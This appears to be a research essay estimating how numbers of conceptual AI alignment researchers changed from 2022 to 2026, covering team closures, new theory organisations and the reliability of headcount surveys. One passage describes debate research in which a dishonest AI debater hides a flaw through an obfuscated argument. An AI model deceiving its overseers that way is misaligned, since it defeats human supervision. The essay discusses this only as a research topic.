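Iterated amplification is a better example of conceptual work at OpenAI. AI Watch associates it with the company and with Paul Christiano. To supervise a strong AI, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of a weaker one, and the next AI is trained on the result. But Christiano founded ARC in 2021, two years before the Superalignment team existed, so OpenAI can't have lost the agenda's main proponent in 2024.

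The team also lasted less than a year, so its creation and end cancel out in a comparison of 2022 with 2026, whatever its members worked on. A comparison starting in late 2023 would show a loss, mainly of experimenters, though some of that loss was people changing employers. Leike went to Anthropic to continue alignment research, while Sutskever co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

### A departure that reversed itself

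ARC temporarily lost a theorist, Christiano, but stayed open throughout and kept its theoretical agenda. In spring 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. ARC's 2025 staff page lists five full-time researchers, not including him. He returned in 2026, so a comparison of 2023 with late 2026 would not show that he had left.

### What the documented departures add up to

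A post counts as abolished in the table if an employer ended the team or institute it belonged to, even if the researcher continued the same work elsewhere. The columns therefore overlap, as with Demski, who continued his research after his post was abolished. Duleba isn't in the table because she was a new arrival.

Only Benson-Tilsen is documented as having left conceptual work with no sign of a return, and he may have left before 2024. More people probably left than the record shows, because people who give up a research field seldom announce it, while those who continue leave papers and grant applications behind.

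| Programme | Conceptual posts abolished | Left conceptual work | Moved elsewhere and continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, cuts from late 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| MIRI's agent foundations team, June 2024 | At least 2; total unknown | Unknown | Demski; Garrabrant planned to, outcome unknown |
| MIRI, Benson-Tilsen's departure, date unknown | Unknown | 1 | 0 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, April 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
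| OpenAI's Superalignment team, May 2024 | Unknown, probably few | Unknown | Unknown |
| ARC, Christiano's departure, 2024 | None known | 1, who returned in 2026 | 0 |

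## Which theory programmes started or grew?

By early September 2026, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, the two documented members of the team that MIRI disbanded, had joined a new agent foundations team at Resolution, the theory organisation that launched in June as Sequent. Resolution is probably the largest theory programme to start since 2023, but several smaller ones came first, and its founders came from two of them. Adding up the arrivals at each programme would therefore double-count anyone who joined a small group from outside the field and later moved to Resolution.

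### The small research groups

ARC, Christiano's theory group, was founded before the closures. When Resolution launched, it wrote that ARC and another theory group, Simplex, were scaling up. The number of people either group has hired is unknown.

Simplex uses computational mechanics, a theory of how much a system must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Developers train language models to predict the next word, so the theory suggests what a model should keep track of, and researchers can test whether it does. This research is therefore partly theory-led and partly empirical.

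Timaeus is better documented. *Announcing Timaeus* (Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced it in October 2023 as an organisation for singular learning theory and "developmental interpretability", the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. Its research director, Daniel Murfet, was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who later gave up tenure to work on alignment. He counts as a newcomer to the field because he came from pure mathematics rather than another alignment group. The executive director, Jesse Hoogland, had studied theoretical physics and co-founded a health-technology company (Timaeus, 2023).

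In its review of 2024, Timaeus said that a series of papers had confirmed key predictions of the theory and that it had extended its techniques to models with billions of parameters. For 2025, it planned to focus on methods that could make current and near-future frontier models safer. Much of this work is experimental, so counting all of Timaeus's staff as conceptual researchers would overstate how much conceptual research it does.

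The Alignment Team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, didn't exist in 2022 either. It ran a £30 million funding programme, the Alignment Project, and did its own research. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had contributed to the theory of debate. The team's size is unknown, as is the number who stayed after Resolution began recruiting from it.

Dovetail is one of the few newer groups that work on agent foundations. *Contributors*, an undated page on its website, includes Alfred Harwood, who has a doctorate in physics and became interested in the subject at a training camp in January 2024, and José Pedro Faustino, an undergraduate in São Paulo. Harwood therefore entered the field, in the narrow sense, after 2023 and shortly before MIRI ended its own team. It is unknown how many people contribute to Dovetail or how many do so full time.

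Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, is relevant here mainly as a training organisation. It worked with Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, to run a pilot research residency and Iliad's summer 2026 fellowship. Its trainees are best counted where they go on to work.

### Agent foundations at Google DeepMind

When Nguyen and Barnett edited their *PSA*, they added Google DeepMind's agent foundations work to their short list of direct alignment research. The company's own account supports this only in part. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe two years of research by the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, DeepMind's main group working on existential risk from AI. They don't mention an agent foundations team. (Nguyen and Barnett could have had a different group in mind.)

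The closest match is Causal Alignment, a line of work that aims to understand agency more deeply. Its researchers proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a world model, meaning an internal picture of how its surroundings respond to its actions. They also showed that an observer can recover this picture from the agent's behaviour without assuming that the agent is highly rational. The theorem is about agents in general, so it meets the narrow test. The same researchers also do empirical work, developing ways to measure how goal-directed language models are.

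DeepMind also does theory-led work on debate. A known problem is the "obfuscated argument", in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones. The opponent knows there is a flaw somewhere but can't tell where. In DeepMind's "prover-estimator" version, the opponent gives a probability for each claim instead of picking one to attack. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, which it can't do because it has obscured the argument from itself too. This is a theoretical advance, but Shah and Farquhar say most of the effort on debate now goes into experiments.

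They also describe a shift away from conceptual work. The team used to work on "more conceptual alignment approaches" that it thought could scale to superintelligence, and it avoided the day-to-day problems of Gemini, Google's language model. It now expects progress on current models to carry over to later ones, so its Deep Alignment researchers work closely with the Gemini teams. If some of them used to do conceptual work, the FTE count for that work fell without anyone leaving DeepMind. The company has quite possibly lost more conceptual work since 2023 than it has gained.

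### Iliad's conferences and courses

In 2021, Adam Shimi wanted a journal or a conference for alignment. Iliad now runs a conference series and is starting a journal. It held its first conference in summer 2024. Iliad reported that more than 100 people attended the second, ODYSSEY, in Berkeley in August 2025. Iliad (2026) describes the third, in 2026, as a five-day meeting of more than 100 people. Participants can propose and lead their own sessions, on subjects that include singular learning theory, agent foundations and debate.

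These figures show a lasting community, but not whether it is growing, since "more than 100" could describe 105 people or 190. They also can't be converted into FTEs, because a curious student and a researcher who has worked on the subject for ten years each count as one participant.

Iliad's courses are a better sign of growth. The Iliad Intensive, which began in April 2026, is a month of full-time teaching, with more mathematics and less programming than ARENA, a well-known course for alignment engineers. According to Iliad, 40 people applied for the first course and 16 took part. Later ones might have up to 30 students. According to its autumn programme, Iliad scheduled further courses for June, August, September, October and November, all four weeks long except August's, which lasted three.

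The six courses would teach 96 people in 2026 if each had 16 students, or 166 if the last five each had 30. The higher figure is plausible, since Iliad told a late-summer applicant that the numbers of applicants and places were both growing quickly. But hardly any of this is research yet, because the students spend their month learning and many are new to the subject. Iliad told one applicant, who had taken calculus and probability at university and taught himself linear algebra and real analysis, that this background would probably have got him into the April course.

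Iliad's fellowship gives fellows about three months to do their own research with a mentor. Iliad says it is hard to get in without either substantial mathematical research experience or a good performance in the Intensive. It planned the first cohort for June to August 2026 and a second for September to December. In August it added three more, starting in October, November and December. Iliad (2026) explained that it had enough good applicants and thought little time was left before very capable AI. The October cohort lasts 11 weeks and the other two last 14, with an optional break over the holidays.

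The number of fellows is unknown, and Iliad would need 40 three-month fellows a year to add ten FTEs. Adding up participants across programmes would count some people twice, because Iliad encourages Intensive students to go on to the fellowship.

It is also unknown how many participants stay in the field, and it is too early to expect a good answer because the first fellowship ended in August 2026. So far, Iliad is strong evidence that mathematicians want to enter the field, but weak evidence that they have found jobs in it. A useful follow-up would be to ask the fellows, a year after the fellowship, how much of their time they spend on alignment and how much of that is theory.

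### Resolution's founders and staff

Resolution has seven founders. Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from the UK institute's Alignment Team, and Murfet, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. More researchers from both groups joined them. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the founders changed the name two weeks after the launch, when they learned that a software-verification startup was already called Sequent.

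The launch itself added nobody to conceptual research, because it only moved people between employers. Holness-Tofts wouldn't have counted as a conceptual researcher anyway, since he led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. A comparison between 2022 and late 2026 should still include people who entered the field through Timaeus or the UK team.

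Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years of its launch. It argued that a big organisation was needed because "no large theory organizations exist", although it praised ARC and Simplex as excellent, growing institutes. Resolution had an obvious interest in claiming that no large ones exist, but the claim fits what is known about the size of ARC and of MIRI's former team.

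By about the start of August 2026, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was "approaching 30 staff", according to a notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. That is close to three quarters of the lower target after two months, but part of it comes from the merger. The size of Timaeus is unknown, so we can't subtract the people who only changed employers. The notice was also an advertisement for a chief operating officer, and its figure includes staff who do no research.

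Even at full size, Resolution would add fewer conceptual researchers to the field than its total headcount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it reaches 60 FTEs, with 15 in operations and engineering, 15 mainly running experiments, and 30 doing theory. If 20 of the 30 came from other alignment groups that didn't replace them, Resolution would have added 10 conceptual FTEs to the field.

Resolution's hiring policy makes the problem worse, because it mainly wants experienced researchers and has no plans to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship. Resolution admits that experienced people are scarce and that it may add to the shortage by competing for them. Its founders worry about the effect on younger researchers and would like others to create something like postdoctoral posts. Iliad is training people whom Resolution mostly won't hire yet, so the supply of beginners could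 grow much faster than the number of lasting theory jobs.

But Resolution is under some pressure to expand quickly. Of the $160 million it received from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution can meet a hiring goal by recruiting from universities or from ARC, but only recruiting from universities would increase the number of theorists in the field.

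One new team may bring in more outsiders. In *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, Resolution advertised for people with doctorates in subjects such as philosophy, cognitive science and mathematics, including people new to alignment. The advertisement gave preference to applications received by 28 September 2026. Possible topics include what it would mean for a model to be honest, whether "character" is a sensible thing to train for, and which kinds of conceptual work people can safely leave to AI. Some projects would be purely conceptual, which would raise the broad count, and others would be collaborations with experimenters.

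### MIRI's old team in a new home

The agent foundations team has five named members: Jeremy Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team will continue research in the spirit of MIRI's former team. He expects to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

This settles what became of Garrabrant, who had planned to work independently after MIRI let the team go. It also greatly weakens the argument that the closure ended this line of research. But the gain in headcount is small. Demski already had funding for 2025 and 2026, so his move doesn't add a researcher, though he may now spend less time applying for grants. Eisenstat was listed on MIRI's staff page as recently as spring 2026. If he left MIRI for Resolution, the little technical research MIRI still did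 in-house has shrunk again.

Gillen agrees with much of the pessimism that led MIRI to change course. He thinks this work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority. He still sees value in "continuing to chip away" at what alignment will eventually require. MIRI's leaders thought the poor outlook was a reason to stop supporting the team. He and they disagree about whether a small chance of having enough time justifies continuing the research.

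He also says that joining Resolution doesn't mean he endorses everything else it does. Resolution's planned structure allows for this, with a handful of research directors who each control their own hiring and agenda and report to Irving. It's unclear whether agent foundations would stay protected if money got tight, because the founders warn that urgent work on current models tends to draw people away from longer-term bets, even inside their own organisation.

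### Two institutes led from outside the field

Jacob Tsimerman and Andrew Critch founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September 2026. Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had won the Fields Medal that summer and had first announced that he would join OpenAI. Critch is at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The institute is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields, according to Jackson's interview *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* in the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

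If the institute succeeds, it could add more conceptual researchers than any other new programme, because it is recruiting from disciplines where few people work on alignment. But its first research term doesn't begin until January 2027, and it was still looking for more donors when the interview appeared. A count for late 2026 should include only its founders and any staff already at work. It would also matter whether people come for years or for a single term.

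Two cryptographers, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, started the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to do so. RESI wants to copy the way cryptography became a science. People used to invent codes, wait for someone to break them, and patch them. Researchers then defined precisely what makes a code secure and built codes that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. RESI hopes to specify safety properties first, then find mechanisms that provably have them.

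Work of this kind is theory-led, although some of it may fall outside alignment. RESI's possible topics range from checking work that people delegate to AI, which is close to debate, to legal mechanisms for superintelligence, which would count as non-technical AI safety work. It had not yet chosen its topics or working-group leaders when it described its plans. The founders add capacity to the field, but it is unknown how much of their week they will give to the institute.

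| Programme | Start | Documented size | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 2021 | 5 full-time researchers in 2025 | Heuristic explanations of neural networks |
| Timaeus | October 2023 | Unknown; merged with Resolution in 2026 | Singular learning theory |
| UK institute's Alignment Team | 2023 or later | Unknown; at least 3 people left for Resolution | Debate and other ways to supervise capable AI |
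| Simplex | Unknown | Unknown | Computational mechanics |
| Dovetail | Unknown | At least 2 contributors | Agent foundations |
| Principles of Intelligence | Unknown | Unknown | Research training |
| DeepMind's Causal Alignment work | Unknown | Unknown | Theory of agency |
| Iliad | 2024 (first conference) | 16 students in its first course | Training in mathematical alignment research |
| Resolution | June 2026 | Almost 30 staff by about August 2026 | Several kinds of theory, with experiments |
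| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | September 2026 | 2 founders; plans for dozens of staff | Mathematical foundations of AI safety |
| RESI | Unknown | 3 founders | Cryptography-style guarantees |

### From decision theory to learning theory

The older agent foundations work studied how an idealised agent should reason, especially about itself. Most of the newer programmes start with a neural network or a training procedure and study what it will produce. Only two of the 20 one-day modules in Iliad's first course were squarely about agent foundations. One covered agent foundations as such, and the other covered idealised agents, including AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. There were separate days for singular learning theory, training dynamics, debate and heuristic arguments. Resolution's launch plan listed agent foundations as one item under game theory.

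Resolution's aims show what the newer theory is for. One is an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably unlikely once quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Theorists have such proofs for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution aims to prove guarantees under assumptions about how training works, not for neural networks themselves, and then to make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible. The obvious weakness is that the proof doesn't apply where the assumptions fail, and the system might behave worst in those cases. Resolution accepts that its theorems won't strictly hold for real systems and plans to test them by experiment too.

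Debate shows why it wants several kinds of theory in one place. Suppose theorists prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone. The proof is of little use if training never gets the debaters there, perhaps because they settle early on a misleading style that usually wins. Theorists can use complexity theory and game theory to identify the safe equilibrium, but they need a theory of learning to predict whether training will reach it.

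None of this replaces the older questions. Learning theory might explain how a network acquired a safety property during training, but it wouldn't show whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep that property, which is the subject of Demski's work on trust. A theorem about self-modifying agents also can't show that a particular training run produced an agent the theorem applies to.

Resolution's agent foundations team continues several of the old topics. It is working on trust, new foundations for game theory, and concepts, where it builds on Eisenstat's "Condensation". Gillen also lists logical induction, two decision theories and corrigibility as work the team wants to build on, but none of them is among the three current projects he gives as examples. Decision theory could easily become part of the game theory work. Corrigibility seems more likely to be neglected. Demski hopes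 that a theory of concepts will help to define it, but a definition would still leave the problem of designing an agent that accepts being switched off.

Some other programmes have no clear successor. None of the new groups' plans include Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", from the Future of Humanity Institute. The closest match is RESI's possible interest in modular architectures, which would also build AI from separate parts. Iliad's course spends at most a day on learning human values from people's imperfect behaviour, under the theory of reward learning, and Resolution's philosophers are more interested in which values a model should have than in how it could infer them. MIRI's engineering-heavy search for alternatives to ordinary machine learning seems to have ended, although MIRI kept so much of it private that outsiders might not recognise a successor.

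## Has the number of conceptual researchers fallen, or only their share?

The main headcounts of the whole field come from Stephen McAleese. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he estimated that AI safety had about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in non-technical work in 2022. His 2025 update raised these figures to about 600 and 500. By these estimates, technical research doubled in three years, while non-technical work grew fivefold.

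### How McAleese counts

McAleese looked for organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then checked each one's website, team page, LinkedIn profiles and recent output. He describes his FTE figure for each as an intuitive guess based on what he found. His 2025 list has about 70 technical and 45 to 49 non-technical organisations, depending on the version.

Some of the guesses are clearly too low. He gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 technical FTEs, but somebody who works there put the number at about 18. He gave Google DeepMind 30, but a reader thought its safety team had more than 40. The gap may be largest at OpenAI. He gave it 15, but Arb Research put safety teams at under 3% of its staff, which could mean up to 90 people at a company of about 3,000. Readers also noticed that he left out Chinese institutes and academics who do safety research without calling it that.

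Other guesses are too high. McAleese counted 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

These errors probably aren't spread evenly. Most of the uncounted people at companies are likely experimenters, so the list makes theory look like a larger part of the field than it is. The list also leaves out almost all independent theorists, which has the opposite effect.

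### How a fixed size hides shrinkage

The 2025 list has one FTE figure per organisation, and McAleese used it for every year since the organisation was founded. His totals therefore include 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it started. He agreed with a reader that this made his early totals too high.

It also hides any change inside a surviving organisation, because McAleese's totals can change only when an organisation opens or closes. Suppose a theory group shrank from 20 FTEs in 2022 to 8 in 2025, while a group that tests models grew from 5 to 30. Theory's share of their combined staff would have fallen from 80% to 21%. His method would put 8 and 30 in both years, so theory would seem to have lost nobody and to have had a 21% share throughout.

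MIRI's technical research staff did shrink. The list shows 10 technical FTEs at MIRI every year from 2000 until 2024, when the figure drops to zero. It omits the cuts that MIRI began in late 2020 and the small amount of technical research that MIRI said it still supported in 2025.

For his 2022 count, McAleese assumed that each organisation had started with one FTE and grown linearly to its size at the time. He also knew of fewer organisations than in 2025. The doubling from 300 to 600 therefore compares counts that used different lists and methods. Adding up the organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 gives a different starting figure.

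| | 2022, as estimated in 2022 | 2022, from the 2025 list | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | about 400 | about 600 | 50% to 100% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | about 290 | about 500 | 70% to 400% |

The lower growth figures are probably too low, because many organisations that existed in 2022 have since hired people, and the 2025 list counts those hires as if they had been there in 2022. The higher figures are probably too high, because some of the apparent growth comes from McAleese finding organisations he had missed. Technical research most likely grew by between 50% and 100%, so conceptual research may have needed to grow by only 50%, rather than double, to keep its share.

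The starting figure for non-technical work is even less reliable. A commenter on the 2022 post went through the organisations and cut the estimate from 93 FTEs to about 55, mostly by removing people who weren't working on AI safety. McAleese then re-estimated the numbers for many of the organisations. Non-technical work grew by 70% or by a factor of nine, depending on which baseline is right. Google Scholar tags provide some separate evidence of fast growth. McAleese found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 in 2025, though people can adopt a tag without changing jobs.

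Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026. McAleese's fitted curve shows technical research growing by 21% a year, and Arb Research also put the field's growth at around 20%. If that continued, the technical field would have about 720 FTEs in late 2026, though this extrapolation could easily be off by a hundred in either direction.

### Agent foundations on the same list

The agent foundations category in McAleese's 2025 list had 17 FTEs in 2022, with 10 at MIRI, 5 at Dovetail and 2 at CORAL. By 2025, MIRI was no longer in the category and Orthogonal, a small theory group, had joined with 1, so the total had fallen by about half, to 8. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of an absolute decline.

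I wouldn't rely on the apparent halving. The whole fall comes from the 10 FTEs counted at MIRI in 2022, which are a guess. MIRI is no longer on the list in 2025, so the count also leaves out Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat, who are now all at Resolution. Adding them back brings the 2025 total to 11. If MIRI's team had only five people in 2022, the total for that year would be 12, and the fall would be just one.

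The answer also depends heavily on which groups on the list count as conceptual research. ARC has its own category, "theoretical AI safety research", with 4 FTEs throughout. Adding it to agent foundations gives 21 FTEs in 2022 and 12 in 2025, still a steep fall. But McAleese classed Timaeus (8) and Simplex (2) as interpretability. Counting them as theory brings the 2025 total to 22, slightly above the 2022 total. Some of their work is experimental, so the 2025 figure for theory-led research on this list lies between 12 and 22.

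### What the shallow reviews found

The annual shallow reviews of technical AI safety, which began in 2023, sort the field by research agenda, so they include people that a list of organisations misses. They give FTE estimates for most agendas. These are the entries in the theory section of the 2025 edition.

| Agenda | What it studies | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Agency, decision theory, abstraction | No estimate |
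| Tiling agents | Whether self-modifying agents keep their goals | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces | Goals described independently of hardware | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Safety proofs that hold with enough data and training | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Predicting a neural network's behaviour by deduction | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Formal models of power-seeking and shutdown | 1–10 |
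| Other corrigibility | Obstacles to making AI accept correction | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Concepts that different minds would share | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 |
| **Total** | | **14–73** |

The most obvious problem is that agent foundations, the agenda whose decline people worry about, has no estimate. Its entry names eight people, including Demski, Eisenstat and an undergraduate, but that list isn't a headcount. Debate has no estimate either, and Arb Research filed it outside theory. Singular learning theory and computational mechanics are in the interpretability section, under two agendas with 10 to 50 FTEs each, and many people in those agendas run experiments.

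There is also double counting. Demski appears under both agent foundations and tiling agents, and Eisenstat under both agent foundations and natural abstractions. John Wentworth and David Lorell appear under behaviour alignment theory as well as natural abstractions. If all seven agendas that belong mostly to agent foundations really had as many people as their upper limits allow, it would be odd that their entries name only about 28 different people between them. (The compilers list "some names", so a few more are surely missing.)

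The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and say they aren't specialists in most of the field. They also missed some errors in editing. One company pointed out that its entry contained three invented paper titles and a link to a nonexistent critique. This is only weak evidence about the theory estimates, but it's a reason not to treat the difference between 5 and 8 FTEs as meaningful.

### Three editions, three taxonomies

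The 2023 edition mostly gave single numbers, while later editions gave ranges. Its theory section totals 45–49 FTEs, excluding research on cooperation between AIs. But 17 of those FTEs belonged to three programmes for building AI to be safer from the start, such as Conjecture's attempt to imitate human reasoning. The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), moved this kind of work out of the theory section. This reclassification alone would make theory appear to have lost more than a third of its people.

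Without those 17, the 2023 edition has 28–32 FTEs in theory. Again leaving out cooperation, the 2024 edition has 13.5–85.5 and the 2025 edition has 14–73. The later ranges are wider because the compilers had switched from guesses like "3" to ranges like "1–10". The low end halved after 2023 and the high end more than doubled, but because of that switch, neither change is evidence that theory shrank or grew.

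One way around this is to choose a single value for each range. For "1–10", 3 is probably more realistic than the midpoint of 5.5, because most of these agendas consist of one or two well-known researchers and a few collaborators.

| Edition | Sum of low ends | Sum of high ends | Sum using midpoints | Sum if "1–10" means 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28 | 32 | 30 | 30 |
| 2024 | 13.5 | 85.5 | about 50 | about 30 |
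| 2025 | 14 | 73 | about 44 | about 28 |

Theory grew by nearly half between 2023 and 2025 if one uses midpoints, but hardly changed if one uses 3 instead. Whether it grew therefore depends on how one reads a range that the compilers chose in an hour or two, so the reviews can't establish growth or decline. They do make a collapse look unlikely, because only quite a pessimistic reading of the later ranges would give a large fall.

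Even the flat line compares editions that cover different teams and agendas. The 2023 edition has no estimate for ARC's theory team, and its theory part has no entry for MIRI's agent foundations team, which still existed. By 2025 the separate theory entries for shard theory (on how an AI's goals might form from many small influences) and for causal models of agents were gone, and one for asymptotic guarantees had appeared. Counting names would wrongly make Demski look like a new arrival in 2025, because he isn't named in the theory part in 2024 but is in two entries the next year.

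The reviews can also keep counting teams after they have closed. In December 2024, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* still listed 10–50 FTEs for OpenAI's Superalignment agenda, seven months after OpenAI disbanded the team.

### The growth of experimental work

The reviews give much clearer evidence that work on evaluations grew. In late 2023 the compilers counted 13 FTEs on evaluations at one organisation and about 50 elsewhere. A year later they put the total at more than 100. By 2025 there was enough of this work to get its own top-level section, with 12 agendas on topics ranging from deception to biological weapons. The low estimates for those agendas add up to about 360, compared with 14 for theory. The same people are probably counted under several agendas, so 360 is too high for a minimum, but overlap can't explain a gap that size.

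Part of the growth comes from better searching. The compilers collected about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and they attribute the increase both to a larger field and to a more thorough search. But better searching should also have raised the estimates for theory, and those barely changed.

The largest figure in the reviews is for "iterative alignment", their name for RLHF and similar training at AI companies. Arb Research put it at over 500 FTEs "in some sense" in 2025, which is several times the largest plausible number of theorists and nearly as many people as McAleese's total for the entire technical field.

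However, the estimates for this work can't show a trend. The figure was about 1,000 in the 2023 edition and at least 1,000 in the 2024 edition. Taken literally, the estimates mean that the companies lost half of these staff during a hiring boom. Adding them to the technical total would make the field appear to shrink from about 1,400 FTEs in 2023 to 1,100 in 2025, and a constant number of theorists would gain in share. The estimates depend heavily on the phrase "in some sense", because it is hard to decide how much of a commercial training team's week counts as safety research. It's safer to leave these teams out at every date, as McAleese mostly does.

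### Was there more theory in 2023 than the counts suggest?

The 2023 figures may be missing people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who soon joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote that year that many alignment researchers were doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real machine-learning models. He accepted an estimate of 300 alignment researchers in total. If "many" meant a quarter, there would have been 75 theorists, more than twice as many as the first shallow review suggests.

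This number is an impression, and he had no reason to be careful with it. He was arguing that alignment is a machine-learning problem and that too few people treated it as one, so theory would have stood out to him. When he went through the field group by group, the theory he described was Paul Christiano's work at ARC and "MIRI and similar independent researchers". Neither ARC nor MIRI had dozens of theorists.

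The main uncertainty is how many independent researchers there were. Around 2022 and 2023, some people worked on theory from small personal grants, without an organisation or a named agenda, so they could easily be missing from both McAleese's list and the reviews. If there were 40 of them and most have since left, the number of conceptual researchers has fallen without anyone recording it, but if there were only 10, their leaving hardly affects the total. There is no count for those years that shows which figure is closer.

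### A ledger for 2023, 2025 and 2026

The estimates below start in late 2023, when the first shallow review came out. If technical research grew steadily from 300–400 FTEs in 2022 to 600 in 2025, it had about 380–460 then. The percentages are shares of technical FTEs, using 600 for 2025 and the extrapolated 720 for late 2026.

| Sense | Late 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (narrow) | 20–40 FTEs (4–11%) | 15–40 (3–7%) | 15–45 (2–6%) |
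| Theory-led (middle) | 30–60 (7–16%) | 30–75 (5–13%) | 35–100 (5–14%) |
| Broad conceptual work | 50–150 (11–39%) | 60–195 (10–33%) | 70–245 (10–34%) |

All of these figures are estimates. For agent foundations in 2023, the range comes from the relevant entries in the first review, minus some likely double counting, plus 2 to 10 people for MIRI. The 2025 range starts from the 28 or so names in the third review. The low end counts them as about half as many full-time researchers, and the high end adds people at DeepMind who study causal models of agents. Because the 2023 and 2025 estimates use different methods, a difference of 5 between them is not evidence of a real change. The figure for late 2026 is only slightly higher because most members of Resolution's agent foundations team were already in the field.

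The theory-led rows add researchers at ARC, people working on the theory of debate, and the theoretical part of singular learning theory and computational mechanics. That comes to about 10–20 FTEs in late 2023 and 15–35 in 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute's work on asymptotic guarantees accounted for 5–10. The range for late 2026 is wide, at 20–55, mainly because it isn't known how many of Resolution's nearly 30 staff do theory, or how much ARC and Simplex have grown.

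The broad rows are the weakest because they rely on a guess that between 5% and 20% of all technical working time goes into informal conceptual work, such as threat models and safety arguments. The same guess applies at all three dates, so the broad numbers rise as the field grows, whatever happened to the amount of conceptual work. They give a rough idea of size but can't show a trend.

### How much growth would have kept the share constant?

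On the estimates above, the technical field grew from its late 2023 size by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 by 2025, and 1.6 to 1.9 by late 2026. The next table applies these factors to a value near the middle of each 2023 range.

| Sense | Assumed FTEs, late 2023 | Needed in 2025 | Needed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 30 | 39–47 | 47–57 |
| Theory-led | 45 | 59–71 | 70–85 |
| Broad | 100 | 130–158 | 157–189 |

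Agent foundations would have needed roughly 17 to 27 more full-time researchers in three years to keep its share of the field. Only a handful of newcomers are known, and MIRI, the largest known employer, closed its team in that time. The share has therefore very likely fallen. The ledger's ranges for 2023 and 2026 overlap, so the share could have held steady if the true figure was near the bottom of the range in 2023 and near the top in 2026. But the surveys would then have to have overcounted agent foundations while MIRI still had its team and missed many people afterwards.

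It isn't clear whether the number of agent foundations researchers fell. McAleese's list shows the number halving, but most of that drop disappears once the people it omits who continued this work are counted. The reviews show no clear change. A small fall since 2023 seems slightly more likely than a small rise, because no group the size of MIRI's old team came from outside the field to replace it. However, the error in each count is larger than the probable change.

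The number of theory-led researchers has probably risen. It could have fallen only if agent foundations lost more people than the rest of theory gained. The biggest documented loss is MIRI's team, which had at most about 10 FTEs on McAleese's list, and several of those people are still doing the same work. Theory outside agent foundations seems to have gained at least a few FTEs since late 2023, and possibly several dozen. The case for a rise is stronger with a 2022 baseline because neither Timaeus nor the UK institute existed then. This argument would fail if a large group of uncounted independent theorists had quit.

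The theory-led share may have risen or fallen. If theory started at 45 FTEs, it would need 70 to 85 in late 2026 to keep its share constant, and the ledger's range for that date is 35 to 100. In 2025 a fall looked fairly likely, because most of that year's range was below the 59 to 71 FTEs needed. Resolution's hiring has made a fall less certain. If 20 of its staff do theory and half of them are new to alignment, it has added 10 of the 25 to 40 more theorists needed to keep the share constant.

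Including non-technical work in the total makes a fall in share more likely under every definition, because policy and advocacy seem to have grown faster than technical research even on the most cautious comparison. In 2025, theory-led research made up between 3% and 7% of the combined 1,100 FTEs. The size of any fall is very uncertain because the non-technical baseline could be 55 or 290.

We don't know whether broad conceptual work has grown or shrunk, either in total or as a share of the field. Suppose people in the technical field spent 15% of their time on informal conceptual work in late 2023 and 10% in late 2026. That would be a large shift towards experiments, and anyone inside a company would notice colleagues writing fewer threat models. Yet with the field growing from 420 to 720 FTEs, the total amount of conceptual work would still have risen from 63 to 72 FTEs.

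## How did funding for conceptual work change?

Nobody can calculate exactly what share of AI safety money went to conceptual work before 2024, because funders seldom record whether a recipient planned to prove theorems or run experiments. They record only who received each grant and roughly what it was for. MIRI is the best place to start because it was the largest theory group and its main funder published the reasons for its grants.

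### MIRI's money before 2024

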